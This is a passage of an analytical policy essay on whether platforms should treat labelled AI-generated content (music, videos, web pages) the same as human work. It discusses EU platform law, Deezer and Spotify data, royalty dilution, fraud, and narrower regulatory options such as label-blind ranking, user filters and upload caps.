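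ITIF calls the change a loss for users, because weaker enforcement could let poor pages benefit from a good site's reputation. If Google separates sections effectively, that loss should be small. The Commission said it would monitor the new arrangement but did not announce a formal end to the investigation.

Simonetta Vezzoso, a researcher at Trento University, told Kirkwood that the investigation might set a precedent for Article 6(12) that would be useful against other platforms. The case is still open with no decision, and Google's concession has probably postponed any precedent. Nobody yet knows whether "conditions of access" include a social network's reasons for showing a business's posts to fewer people.

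Even a favourable answer would help only some AI creators. Article 6(12) protects business users, so it wouldn't cover someone who posts AI videos for fun. It could apply to Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn, which the Commission has designated as social networks, but not to YouTube, which it has designated as a video-sharing service. The DMA doesn't apply at all to Snap, Spotify, Deezer and Tidal, the companies with the strictest rules against AI content, because they are not gatekeepers.

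The compromise may be more useful than a precedent. A video platform could copy it when an established creator starts posting AI-generated clips. Instead of lowering the clips' scores because of the label, the platform could stop counting the popularity of her filmed work in their favour, so that each clip had to attract its own viewers. This would break a label-blind rule, because the platform would still be using the label. But a good clip could make up for that lost advantage, which it can't do under a fixed penalty or outright exclusion.

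### Google's rule on AI-written pages

In February 2023 Google told website owners that its search ranking rewards good content however they produce it, but that using automation mainly to manipulate rankings breaks its spam policies. In March 2024 it broadened its ban on automatically generated spam into a ban on "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, whether software, people or both do the writing.

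Google's rule allows a weather service to generate a page for every town in Europe, because people in each town want their own forecast. A plumbing firm breaks the rule if it generates 5,000 pages of the same boiler advice, each with a different town's name, and would also break it by paying students to write them. On paper, the rule therefore passes the test suggested earlier for the account that posts 500 videos a day, which was whether the platform would keep its limit if people had made everything.

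The practice is harder to judge. Google has to infer a site's purpose, and a site with thousands of AI pages will look more suspicious than one with thousands of human ones. Google's instructions to the people it pays to rate search results have mentioned AI directly since January 2025. They call for the lowest rating when nearly all of a page's main content is copied, paraphrased or AI-generated with little effort, originality or added value. These ratings don't change where individual pages rank, but Google uses them to judge changes to its ranking. A careful AI-written page should be safe, since the rating depends on effort and value as well as origin. But raters see only the finished page, so they have to guess how much work went into it.

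Google's rule harms honest publishers less than a penalty on labelled content would, because it gives them no reason to hide their use of AI. It also shows that a search engine can act against mass-produced pages without penalising content for being AI-generated.

### When the platform owns the generator

Neutral rules about labels don't prevent a platform from favouring one company's AI content over another's. Google, Meta and Snap all offer generators as well as feeds, and each gains when people choose its tools. Suppose two creators make fox videos, one with the platform's own generator and one with a competitor's, and both label them. Each video has a ranking score of 0.30 and needs 0.35 to make the feed. If the platform adds 0.05 for anything made with its own generator, only the first video gets in. An auditor who adds or removes the AI label would find no effect, since the bonus depends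 on the tool.

A platform can do the same thing through exceptions, as Snap does by exempting content edited with its own AI tools. Or it can favour its generator's output outside the ranking formula, with a "make your own" button under each clip or a separate feed for them. In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos in its Meta AI app. None of this proves that a large platform secretly boosts its own generator's videos in its main feed, but the incentive is clear. Höppner's account of Google's coupons describes a sequence to watch for, in which a company first penalises a type of content and then launches its own version.

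A platform that has its own AI generator usually recognises that generator's marks more reliably than anyone else's, so a penalty for detected AI content would fall hardest on its own customers. The company would then be tempted to drop the penalty or exempt its own tools, and an exemption would put competitors at a disadvantage.

YouTube is on the Commission's list of Google's gatekeeper services, but the test for Article 6(5) from the July decision fits this case awkwardly. A generator built into YouTube is a distinct service, and other companies offer similar ones. However, YouTube ranks the videos people make with these generators, and the videos belong to the creators. A court would have to treat a boost for videos made with YouTube's generator as a boost for the generator itself. That is a reasonable reading of "more favourably", since creators would soon learn which tool brings more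 viewers, but the Commission has not tested it. A parity mandate that covered only AI against human content would not cover this problem either, unless it forbade platforms to distinguish between labelled posts by the tool that made them.

### When the ranking model prefers machine-written text

A search engine can also favour AI text without anyone intending it. Older search software mostly counted matching words, but many newer models turn the query and each passage into long lists of numbers and rank passages by how closely the lists match. Engineers train these models on queries paired with relevant passages. If those passages tend to be tidy and stick to the subject, the model may learn to treat tidiness as a sign of relevance and so favour AI rewrites, which are often tidier than the originals.

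Of the two 2026 studies of search models described earlier, one found a preference for AI rewrites, while the other found that the direction of the preference depended on the training data. The second result is evidence against the claim that neural search inherently prefers AI text. It also suggests that a search engine's owner who knew about the bias could reduce it by changing the training data.

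An auditor could fairly easily test whether a search engine favours AI text. They could take 1,000 human passages, pair each with an AI rewrite of the same meaning, and count how often the engine ranks the rewrite higher. An unbiased engine should do so about 500 times, and chance alone would keep the count between roughly 470 and 530 in 19 tests out of 20. A count of 600 would be strong evidence of a preference, but not of unfairness, because some rewrites are clearer, and an engine that ranks clear writing higher is serving its users. The auditor would also need people to judge which passage in each pair was more useful, without knowing which one was written by AI.

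Volume can have the same effect as bias. Suppose a woman writes a good page about foxes in snow, and somebody generates 20 equally relevant paraphrases of it. A neutral ranker would put her page first only about 5% of the time. Engines reduce this problem by filtering out near-duplicates, but paraphrases are harder to catch than copies. Google's ban on mass-produced pages would protect her, but a rule requiring engines to ignore AI origin would not.

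## Whether AI origin is a fair reason to rank content lower

The woman whose fox page loses its place to 20 machine-made paraphrases would be better off if search engines could take AI origin into account. Supporters of parity reply that this would be unfair to people who use AI to make something good. Their complaint is separate from the argument about honest labelling, and it would stand even if every creator already told the truth. It has four steps:

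1. Platforms should rank content on its merits.
2. How somebody made a work is not one of its merits.
3. Content with an open AI label deceives nobody about its origin.
4. So a platform that ranks it lower because of its origin acts arbitrarily.

In *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, Geudens (2026) is happy for the algorithm to bury a song if everybody skips it after seven seconds, and he wants the platform to treat an account as spam if it uploads ten thousand near-identical tracks. Neither measure requires the platform to know whether AI made the music. He also cites an Ipsos survey for Deezer in which 97% of people failed to tell AI songs from a human one. If people need a label before they know they dislike a song, he argues, the label doesn't measure quality.

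That blind test is weaker evidence than it sounds. Participants heard two AI songs and one human song. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, random guessing would have produced a 12.5% pass rate, but only 3% of participants passed. A rate so far below chance suggests that most people made the same mistake, perhaps taking a polished AI song for a human one. With only three songs, the result depends heavily on which ones the organisers picked.

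The claim that platforms should rank on merit is also too strong. Feeds favour recent posts, friends' posts and paid adverts, and few people call that unfair. But supporters of parity can make the weaker claim that a platform shouldn't rank a work lower for something that makes no difference to its audience. The dispute is then about whether AI origin makes a difference.

The claim that labelled content deceives nobody is mostly right, but labels don't inform every reader. In the newsletter experiment described earlier, only about half of the readers who saw a labelled AI image later said that it was AI-generated. A labelled work can also do harm without deceiving anyone.

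### Whether AI content needs rules of its own

Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024), in *Moderating Synthetic Content*, make the general case for ignoring how content is produced. They ask readers to imagine two posts containing the same sentence, which says Berkeley geologists recommend eating a small rock every day. One user made the sentence up and the other copied it from a chatbot. Readers are equally likely to believe either post, so a stricter rule for the chatbot's version would treat the two differently for a reason unrelated to harm. They therefore call the manipulated-media rules of X, TikTok and (until 2024) Meta arbitrary.

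They accept that generative AI "massively increases the problem" of harmful content. They think platforms should respond by enforcing their existing rules better, because the harms (dangerous falsehoods, hatred, sexual humiliation) are old.

A label can change how a post affects people. A fake recording of a politician confessing to fraud may become satire once it is labelled, and then there is no reason to demote it. A sexual deepfake of a real woman humiliates her even if it is labelled, so a platform should remove it either way. The effect of labelling text is less clear, because some readers may believe a claim because the label names a chatbot.

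Their argument supports parity only up to a point. It is mainly about which posts a platform should remove, and they extend it to ranking only in a footnote, as a conjecture. When a reviewer objected that large amounts of harmless synthetic content could still distort people's view of the world, they replied that human content can do this too, since someone who sees only genuine videos of angry student protests will get a false idea of students.

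The reply is fair, but it only considers the harm done by individual posts. Uploading 90,000 AI songs a day might do harm even though one more song harms nobody, and no rule about individual songs will account for that. A rule about quantity could, and it could apply to everyone, so general rules may still be enough if they cover behaviour as well as content.

Fisher and colleagues also make an exception for bots. Someone who posts a generated video is exercising their own freedom of expression, but a bot has no such right, and people have an interest in dealing with other people. They therefore think a platform may reasonably allow bot accounts, demote them or ban them. This exception doesn't cover the man with the fox video, but an account that publishes 500 videos a day without anyone looking at them is close to being a bot, even if it labels every one.

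### People who depend on AI

A penalty on AI origin does the most harm to people who have no other way of making the work. Someone who generates a video of a fox but could film one can avoid the penalty by doing so. A singer who has lost her voice to illness and rebuilds it from old recordings has no such alternative, and neither does a man with paralysed hands who composes by describing music to a model. Fisher and colleagues regard generative AI as one more technology through which people express themselves, and think it presumptively wrong to deny people the tool if they use it responsibly. They were arguing against bans, and demotion is less restrictive because the work stays available to anyone who looks for it.

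The poet Telisha "Nikki" Jones, from Mississippi, is a less extreme case. According to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), she uses the song generator Suno to turn her words into R&B songs, which appear under the name of an invented singer, Xania Monet. The songs have reached the Billboard charts and earned a record deal reportedly worth millions. Because the words are hers, the objection that nobody behind an AI song had anything to say doesn't apply. Spotify's rule on AI Personas would probably still keep her songs out of its recommendations.

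Platforms could exempt disabled creators from a penalty, but those creators would then have to prove a disability to a music service to get the treatment others get without asking. Equal treatment avoids this. The benefit is limited at present because most large platforms do not penalize AI-assisted work, and a singer's rebuilt voice on her own song would often count as AI-assisted.

How often AI origin would count against content depends on where a platform draws the line between "AI-assisted" and "wholly AI-generated", and the usual line is crude. Maya Ackerman, a researcher at Santa Clara University, told MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, that some tools are "prompt in, song out" while others help with one part of a song. Even with Suno, she said, people may supply their own lyrics or spend many hours reworking the sound. Ackerman co-founded a company that sells an AI lyric-writing tool,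 so she has an interest in a generous definition of "AI-assisted", but her description is accurate. David Hoffman of Duke University thinks companies use the difficulty of drawing the line as an excuse. He thinks they should label the clear cases now and then see how many unclear ones remain.

Hoffman is right about labels. A wrong label in a borderline case causes the musician some embarrassment, and platforms can correct it. The same mistake does much more harm when it leads to demotion, so the crude line between AI and human music is a better argument against demotion than against disclosure. Spotify (2026) avoided the problem by asking whether a profile represents an actual human, which it considers a question it can answer clearly. It can, but Jones's case shows that we learn little about the music from the answer.

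### What the upload figures are evidence of

The main argument against equal treatment starts from the quantity of AI content. Deezer received 10,000 wholly AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, 75,000 in April 2026 and almost 90,000 in June, according to StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads* (2026). At the June rate, Deezer would receive about 33 million such tracks a year.

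Cheap production changes which tracks are worth uploading. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator can generate and upload a track for 5 cents and earns a third of a cent per stream. Each track pays for itself after 15 streams, while a song that a band spent $3,000 recording needs 900,000. The law firm Venable (2026) attributes the danger to this change in incentives rather than to abundance itself, since most of the 33 million tracks would do no damage if nobody played them.

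Deezer has published more data than its competitors on what happens to such tracks, in its July release and in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Deezer, 2026). The last row comes from a survey release of 17 November (Deezer, 2026).

| Deezer's figure | Evidence of | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 wholly AI tracks a day, over half of uploads on peak days | How cheap it is to make and upload songs | Whether people hear them |
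| 1–3% of all streams | Little listening to AI tracks on Deezer | How much there would be if Deezer recommended them |
| Up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, against 8% across the catalogue | Heavy use of AI tracks by fraudsters | How many AI creators are fraudsters |
| 57% of about 53,000 people who joined in October had at least one AI track in their playlists | AI music reaching ordinary listeners on other services | How often they play it, and whether they knew |

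Deezer's finding that 85% of streams of AI tracks are fraudulent doesn't establish its conclusion that people upload these tracks primarily for fraud. The figure is a share of streams, and one operator with a network of bots can produce more streams than a thousand amateurs. Deezer also inflates the figure by excluding AI tracks from recommendations, which reduces human listening. If 85 of every 100 streams came from bots and recommendations tripled the human streams from 15 to 45, the fraudulent share would fall to about 65% without any change in the fraud.

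A very small share of AI tracks could produce the 57% figure. If each newcomer brought 500 songs and only one song in 600 was AI-generated, about 57% of them would have at least one. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no AI music. The two groups differ, but if 74% of the newcomers believed the same, at least 31% of them would have had AI tracks without realising it. Keeping those unlabelled songs is some evidence that they liked the music, but it doesn't show whether they would have kept the songs if they had been labelled.

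Deezer is not the only service to report low listening for AI music. In April, Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, said that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were entirely AI-made and that they drew less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*. In an open letter in May, quoted in Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter*, the company put their share of plays at "significantly less than 1%". These figures would show that listeners don't want AI music only if Apple recommended it as readily as other new music.

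### What 5% of listening does to a royalty pool

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay royalties pro rata. They put a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it according to each catalogue's share of all streams. If a service divides a fixed pool of 1,000,000 units among 100 million streams, all of human music, each stream earns 0.01 units and a singer with 200,000 streams earns 2,000 units.

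If AI tracks now take 5% of listening, human artists have 95 million of the 100 million streams and receive 950,000 units. If they all lose the same share of their streams, the singer has 190,000 streams and earns 1,900 units.

She loses the same amount even if nobody stops listening to her. Suppose people play AI music in addition to everything they played before, for instance while they sleep. Total streams rise to about 105.3 million, 5% of them AI tracks. The singer still has 200,000 streams, but because the pool is fixed, each one now earns 0.0095 units, so she again gets 1,900. Human artists would keep their full income only if AI music brought in enough subscribers to enlarge the pool by about 5.3%.

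Fraud changes the result more than anything else. The table applies Deezer's 85% to the 5% of streams:

| Situation | Human artists receive | Uploaders of AI tracks receive |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tracks | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| AI tracks take 5% of streams, all genuine | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| 85% of those streams are fake and the service misses them | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| 85% are fake and the service removes them | about 992,200 | about 7,800 |

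At Deezer's actual level of 1–3% of streams, uploaders of AI tracks receive between 0.15% and 0.46% of the pool by the same calculation. Deezer calls the effect on human artists' royalties minimal and credits its own measures for this. It also cites a study for CISAC, the international body of authors' societies, which found that nearly 25% of creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. Dilution would cut streaming royalties by that much only if AI tracks made up about a quarter of the listening that services pay for, more than eight times the highest share Deezer reports. CISAC's members collect these royalties, so they have an interest in the estimate.

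Even if AI tracks took a large share of human musicians' income, that would not show that demoting the tracks is fair. When a popular new human band takes 5% of listening, other artists also lose 5%, yet few people would think the service should hide the band. Opponents of equal treatment have to explain why AI music should earn less per listen than music by a new human band.

In *It's time for streaming services to act on AI music*, Newton-Rex argues that services should ban music made with AI tools trained on unlicensed songs, or give it less weight in royalties and recommendations, because it competes with the songs used to build those tools. He runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed training data, and was writing after record companies had sued Suno and its rival Udio for training on their recordings without permission. He doesn't want to ban all AI music and supports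 tools that license their data.

If Newton-Rex is right, the unfairness comes from how a model was trained rather than from AI origin, and an AI label doesn't record the training. Two songs could carry the same label even if only one came from a licensed generator. The distinction matters more now that Warner and Universal, among others, have signed licensing deals with the companies they had accused. A penalty based on his argument would have to depend on which generator was used, and it would have no basis for licensed ones.

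### Whether equal rewards weaken human skill

In *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, a machine-learning conference paper, Cao (2026) worries that AI could, in the long term, erode "human temporal learning", the skill and judgment people build up by working on problems for years. Markets used to reward this learning indirectly, because good work was hard to produce without it. AI output looks similar on the surface to work that draws on such learning, so a buyer, editor or platform has to inspect work closely to tell them apart.

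Inspection pays only if

g × Δq ≥ c,

where g is how reliably an inspector can tell the difference (from 0 to 1), Δq is how much more the skilled work is worth, and c is the cost of inspecting one item. If skilled work is worth 10 units and the rest 4, Δq is 6. With g at 0.5, inspection gains 3 units per item, and at a cost of 4 nobody will bother.

Everyone then receives the average value of the pool. If λ is the share of skilled work, the average is

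λ × 10 + (1 − λ) × 4.

At λ = 80% this gives a reward of 8.8 units, so a skilled producer whose costs are 8 can keep producing. At λ = 60% the reward is 7.6, so she stops. Her exit lowers λ further, which lowers the reward for those who remain.

Cao argues that labels don't solve this, even though they identify AI content at almost no cost, because platforms pay for attention, and two videos that attract the same attention earn the same whether or not one has a label. The evidence is that YouTube and Spotify promised not to penalise disclosure. Spotify has since stopped recommending AI Personas, and Snap, Deezer and Tidal have gone further, so Cao's description now fits YouTube and Meta better than the industry as a whole. Cao would like platforms to favour human authorship in recommendations and payments where they can afford to, which a parity mandate would forbid.

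There are three difficulties with using this argument against parity. The first is that Cao defines skilled work by the learning behind it and allows that both skilled and unskilled producers may use AI. By that definition, a film editor with 20 years' experience who generates a sequence is doing skilled work, while somebody who happens to film a passing fox on their phone is not. Ranking AI-labelled content lower would put the editor's sequence below the fox video.

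Cao also wants producers to disclose how they work, but notes that those who benefit from being indistinguishable have no reason to do so voluntarily. Paying less for labelled work would give them more reason to hide their methods, so this part of the proposed remedy would discourage the disclosure that the remedy depends on.

Cao concedes that if AI work really is as good, replacing costly human work may be efficient for things people simply consume. A fox video nearly fits that description. The concern applies better to research, reference works and journalism, because later work builds on them. The evidence comes from the same areas and includes a roughly 47-fold jump in formulaic papers based on one American health database. None of it measures whether skilled creators leave a platform because labelled AI content competes with them on equal terms.

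### Whether human authorship is itself a merit

The weakest part of the fairness argument is the assumption that origin is irrelevant to merit, because people often value things for how they came about. A letter from a friend is worth more than the same words from a stranger's template. A marathon time would mean nothing if the runner had covered the distance by car. A photograph of a fox can prove that a fox was there, which a generated picture can't do.

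The blind test doesn't settle this. Few people could taste whether a coffee grower had received a fair price, yet it is sensible to care about that and look for a label. The songwriter Tift Merritt, speaking to MyJoyOnline, compared labels on AI music to those on organic food. Geudens is right that such a label is not quality control, but it gives people information about something else they may care about.

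The new Deezer survey of 9,000 people in eight countries suggests that many do want AI origin to count against a song. In the survey, 54% said it would be unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, and 60% would keep wholly AI-generated songs out of the main charts. People were more accepting when the artist did more of the work, but still only 45% found it acceptable for the artist to produce, mix or master with AI. The public is therefore less accepting of AI in music than most platforms are.

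But people differ in how much they care about human authorship, and for some purposes it doesn't matter at all. Someone who plays rain sounds to fall asleep has no relationship with a performer to lose. Michigan Public reports that about a third of people surveyed by the entertainment data company Luminate were indifferent to AI music. A platform that demotes all labelled work applies the values of listeners who care about human authorship to those who don't. Demotion is easier to justify on a service that presents itself as a home for human musicians, as Bandcamp now does, because its users know this when they choose it.

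### Origin as a stand-in for spam

Many platforms defend penalties on AI content by pointing to the spam among it. AI origin is an informative sign of fraud on Deezer, because up to 85% of AI-track streams are fraudulent, compared with 8% of all streams. But if AI tracks accounted for 1–3% of listening in 2025, their fraudulent streams made up at most about 2.6% of all streams. At least two thirds of the fraud therefore involved tracks that Deezer's detector had not identified as AI. Deezer could have blocked every track it identified as AI and still had most of the fraud, while shutting out the creators behind the 15% or more of AI-track streams that were legitimate.

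Platforms can act directly against uploaders' spamming, and at very large scale. Paul (2026) reports in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* that Spotify removed 75 million tracks it identified as slop or spam and filtered 50 million more out of recommendations. Holt (2026) notes in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* that Spotify has not necessarily deleted the 50 million. The totals also mix AI tracks with other spam, so they don't show how well Spotify's filters catch mass-produced AI music.

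With direct methods, a service can recognise fake streams only after bots have started playing a track, but it can detect AI origin on the day of upload. A penalty on AI origin therefore prevents some fraud that the service could otherwise only punish afterwards. The delay hardly matters for royalties, because a service that spots fake streams before it pays can leave them out of the pool, as Deezer does. It matters more for recommendations, since listeners will already have heard the spam.

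Neutral rules can also harm people who didn't cause the flood of AI content. In July, Deezer said it would delete AI tracks that nobody had streamed for six months. Strict parity would require it to apply the same rule to human music or drop it. Applying it to everyone would delete the recordings of school choirs and amateur bands whose only listeners are their families, and who cost the service almost nothing because there are comparatively few of them. Another neutral rule, a limit on how much one account may upload, would spare them.

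It is usually objectionable to judge people by the record of a group they can't leave. Most people who use AI chose to, so the objection is weaker here than for a trait like sex or race. But it is strong again for a singer who can sing only with an AI voice.

### Informed choice or prejudice

When platforms say that audiences prefer human work, that preference may be informed or mistaken. Some people know roughly what AI did and still want something else. Others wrongly assume, for example, that a labelled article must be inaccurate or that its author did nothing. A fair platform has reason to respect the informed preference but no good reason to amplify the mistaken one.

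The evidence is mixed. In the British experiment described earlier, unfamiliarity with generative AI seems to explain part of why labelled articles were judged less accurate. Opinion of AI in music, however, has worsened as more people have used AI. Between the two Deezer surveys, the share of all respondents who had used AI at least a few times rose by 12 points to 84%, while the share in the United States who consider it a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points to 37%. Luminate likewise found that net interest in AI music dropped from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025. It didn't ask why, but the report's author, Audrey Schomer, thought campaigns by musicians might have played a part. Such campaigns could have either informed people or stirred up hostility, so it isn't clear which kind of preference is growing.

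Platforms can avoid making this judgement by letting people choose. In the 2026 survey, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out wholly AI-generated music, down from 45% a year earlier, while 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Ranking AI music lower for everyone suits the first group but makes the second search for it. Deezer has promised a filter by the end of the year, which would serve both groups if Deezer also resumed recommending AI tracks to people who leave it off. Spotify had no such filter, so Cedrik Sixtus, a software developer in Leipzig, wrote a tool that blocks more than 4,700 suspected AI artists, and hundreds of people have downloaded it. His list relies partly on clues such as AI-style cover art, so it will have caught some human musicians, which reliable labels would help prevent.

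### Whose interests count

Creators on both sides have claims, but different ones. A human musician can fairly ask a service to stop bots from taking money from the pool, but not to protect her from a rival whom informed listeners prefer, any more than she could if the rival were another band. The man with the labelled fox video can ask that viewers get a chance to judge his work, though not that they like it.

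In the latest survey, 80% of people wanted labels on AI music, including work that AI had only assisted. That is about twice the share of streaming users who wanted a filter. Listeners' interests therefore favour labels and an optional filter over demotion by default. But when a feed is so full of low-effort material that it is hard to find anything good, listeners benefit from firm action against the volume of uploads, whether they come from AI or people.

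Even people who never open the app have an interest in there being skilled musicians and reporters in 20 years' time, and 69% of those surveyed thought wholly AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. A society can decide to support human work for that reason, as it supports orchestras. But if it does so by having platforms demote labelled content, it penalises only the creators who label honestly, not those who hide their use of AI. Support paid from public funds, or from a levy on all AI generators, would not depend on creators disclosing their use of AI.

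Fairness to creators is also a weak basis for a legal duty when they can go elsewhere. A bookshop that sells only handwritten poetry treats poets who print their work unequally, but it doesn't wrong them. But if the few services that reach most listeners all adopted the same policy, creators would be shut out of the market because of the tools they use. This would be most serious for those who can't work without those tools.

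## Narrower rules and how they could be enforced

A legislature that thinks a full parity mandate goes too far could pass a narrower rule. For example, it could stop platforms from penalizing content for being honestly labelled and leave the rest of their ranking alone. The table compares a full mandate, meaning equal eligibility plus origin-blind ranking, with six narrower rules.

| Rule | What it forbids | What it leaves to the platform | How to show a breach | How it fails |
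|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full parity mandate | Worse hosting, recommendation, ranking or pay because of AI origin | Quality and spam rules that apply to everyone | Compare matched human and AI posts | Platforms use stand-ins for AI origin |
| Ban on penalising the label | Using a creator's label against the post | Acting on its own detector | Switch the label and see if treatment changes | The detector does the work instead |
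| Penalties for concealment only | Hiding AI use that needs a label | All ranking, including demotion of labelled work | Prove that AI made an unlabelled post | Weak detection; false accusations |
| Published criteria, reasons and appeals | Unexplained restrictions | The criteria themselves | Compare the published rule, the notice and the logs | Vague criteria satisfy it |
| User controls | Denying users a way to see less AI content | Ranking for everyone who leaves the setting alone | Turn the control on and count what still appears | Few people may use it; it depends on labels |
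| Volume and spam limits for everyone | Limits that bind only AI accounts | How strict the limit is | Compare enforcement on AI and human accounts over the limit | Operators split uploads across accounts |
| Fair access on dominant platforms | Unreasonable terms for business users | Everything on smaller services | Prove dominance, then the unreasonable term | Slow, and misses many strict services |

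### Protecting the creator's declaration

Of these rules, the ban on penalising the label fits the honesty argument most closely. It extends label-blind ranking to hosting, recommendation and pay. Suppose a platform's detector recognises 30% of generated fox videos and the platform halves the reach of those it recognises. If the platform may act only on the detector's result, the man with the fox video has the same 30% chance of losing half his audience whether he labels it or not. Viewers may still dislike the label, but the platform gives him no reason to leave it off.

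Such a rule would be hard to draft. Platforms now apply many labels themselves, so the law would have to distinguish a creator's declaration from a platform's own finding. C2PA records fit neither category because the AI tool that generates the content writes them. If platforms penalize content that carries such a record, creators who remove it gain an advantage. The protection should therefore cover any mark that a creator leaves in place.

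The platform would also have to store the detector's score before reading the declaration. Otherwise it could claim in every case that the detector would have caught the video anyway. The platform might still train the detector on declared videos, so creators' honesty could later be used against them. A legislature might accept that, because a better detector also catches people who hide their use of AI.

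The rule would change little at Snap or Deezer, which act on how a work was made. It would stop Tidal from refusing a track solely because the distributor declared it AI-made.

Rules that only penalise concealment leave platforms free to bury labelled work, and they persuade few creators to label when detection is poor. They also encourage people to label too much. Someone who fears losing reach over a missing label will label even a minor colour correction, which makes labels more common and less informative to viewers.

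### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on online platforms, already requires companies that host users' content to give reasons when they restrict a post for being illegal or breaking their terms. The article expressly covers demotion and the loss of payments. The explanation must include the facts, the rule the post broke, whether software made or assisted the decision, and how to contest it. In 2024 an Amsterdam court found that X had broken this duty by making a user's account harder to find without properly explaining why.

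Article 20 also requires platforms to offer a free internal complaints system, keep it open for at least six months after a decision, and not decide complaints by software alone. Small companies are exempt from this article. The complaints system helps the photographer whose real fox picture is falsely flagged as AI more than a parity mandate would, because she wants the flag removed.

Article 17 has a large gap, though. It applies only when a platform finds that a post breaks a rule. A platform that gives every labelled video a slightly lower score can say that the videos broke no rule and that the label is one ranking signal among hundreds, and the creators then get no notice.

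Article 27 covers that case only in general terms. Platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and why they matter. A company could probably comply by writing that it considers "information about the content", and the man with the fox video would learn nothing from that. A better version would require the platform to disclose any criterion that refers to AI origin, and to say whether it promotes or demotes content and why. The German media authority's rules already require this for categories of content that a platform moves up or down.

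Even a perfect disclosure duty would not change a platform's criteria. Snap could publish its exclusion of AI videos, notify every creator it affects, hear every appeal and still exclude all the videos. Creators would at least know which platforms exclude their work. Because platforms would keep their own criteria, this is the least intrusive rule in the table and probably the easiest to defend in court.

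### Letting users choose

Helberger and colleagues argue that labels give people more control only if they can act on them, for instance by filtering AI content or opting out of it. Several companies have begun to offer this. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) announced a test of a setting that lets people see more or less AI content in their main feed. TikTok has similar settings for dance, sport and food, and said the AI setting was meant to tailor feeds "rather than removing or replacing content in feeds entirely". In a March 2026 announcement for sub-Saharan Africa, TikTok (2026) still described the setting as a test.

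Pinterest, where people collect images, lets users limit AI images by category. In *Introducing Gen AI Labels* (2025), it promised a "see fewer" option for subjects such as beauty and art, where AI images are common. Social Media Today reports that Pinterest then added a "GenAI interests" section to its settings, where people can switch off AI images in categories such as home décor. Users can reverse their choices at any time, according to PPC Land's *Pinterest introduces new controls for AI generated content in feeds*.

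Other services offer less:

- Deezer's planned search filter will cover albums and the related artists as well as tracks, but it won't restore the more than 42 million AI tracks that the company had excluded from recommendations by August 2026.
- The games shop itch.io lets people filter games by whether the developer disclosed generative AI, according to Washenko (2026), in *Itch.io adds a filter for games with gen AI disclosures*.
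- The design service Canva lets users see less AI content in its library, though Collins (2026), in *You can now turn off AI content and features on Canva*, warns that some still gets through.
- Substack's *You told us you wanted more control over your feed* (2026) introduced settings for more or less video, audio or long writing. For AI, the equivalent setting adds labels and doesn't filter.
- YouTube won't block AI content. Oisin (2026), in *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It*, suggests workarounds such as limiting time on Shorts.

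TikTok and Pinterest gave no usage figures when they announced their controls, and Deezer has yet to launch its own. The closest substitute for usage data is Deezer's survey, in which 41% of streaming users wanted a filter, but many of them may never open the settings.

A filter can only be as accurate as the labels it relies on. Pinterest puts the same "AI modified" label on edited and fully generated images, so a person who asks for fewer AI pictures may also miss photographs that were only edited with AI, for example to remove a lamppost. 404 Media's *Pinterest is drowning in a sea of AI slop and auto moderation* describes an artist, Zakuga, who was fighting to have that label removed from her own work.

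A label-blind mandate would outlaw all these filters unless it had the exception for users' own choices suggested earlier. That exception wouldn't cover Deezer's exclusion of AI tracks from recommendations, which no listener chose, or a filter that is on by default. If 41% of listeners turned a filter on, a labelled song could still reach the other 59%. If the filter were on by default and one listener in ten turned it off, the song could reach 10%.

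The exception should cover only what people tell the platform, whether in a setting or by rejecting a post. The artist Eva Toorenent told 404 Media that she had cleared most AI images from her Pinterest board by rejecting them one at a time until the algorithm learned. She plainly made a choice, and the law should respect it. But if a platform could also infer a dislike of AI from someone watching for a few seconds less, almost any demotion would count as the user's wish.

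Platforms could also ask each new user the question once, with neither answer already selected. Tubefilter's *TikTok’s AI labels might not be effective* reports that Kapwing, a video-editing company, found that more than half of the posts TikTok recommends to new accounts are low-effort AI videos. New users would benefit most from being asked because they haven't had time to find the settings.

Filters weaken the incentive to label honestly. In the earlier arithmetic, a labelled video reached 80 people, and labelling became the better choice for creators once platforms caught 25% of unlabelled AI videos. If 41% of viewers filtered out labelled videos, that reach would fall to about 47 people and the threshold would rise to 66%. The real effect would be smaller, because many people who turn on a filter would have scrolled past the video anyway. Platforms can reduce it further by making the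 filter hide the AI videos their detectors find as well as those creators declare.

### Limits for everyone and duties for the largest

A cap on daily uploads limits the flood of AI content, and it can apply regardless of who or what made the content. The law could allow any cap that a platform enforces evenly. To check, a regulator would compare how often the platform blocked AI and human accounts that exceeded the cap. If it had blocked 950 of 1,000 AI accounts but only 500 of 1,000 human ones, it would be enforcing a neutral rule selectively, unless it could explain the gap.

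An operator who posts 500 videos a day can stay within a daily cap of 50 per account by spreading them over ten accounts. Tubefilter reports that TikTok removed 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, which suggests that accounts are easy to create. A cap therefore works only if the platform also links accounts run by the same operator.

Fair-access duties on dominant platforms restrict the companies that creators can't easily avoid, while leaving Bandcamp free to reserve its site for human musicians. The Digital Markets Act imposes such duties on few of the services that exclude AI content. A legislature could instead use the EU's 45-million-user threshold for very large platforms, which would cover Snapchat and Pinterest. But user numbers are a poor measure of how much creators depend on a platform. A music service with 10 million listeners might provide most of one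 musician's income and none of another's.

### Testing a platform from outside

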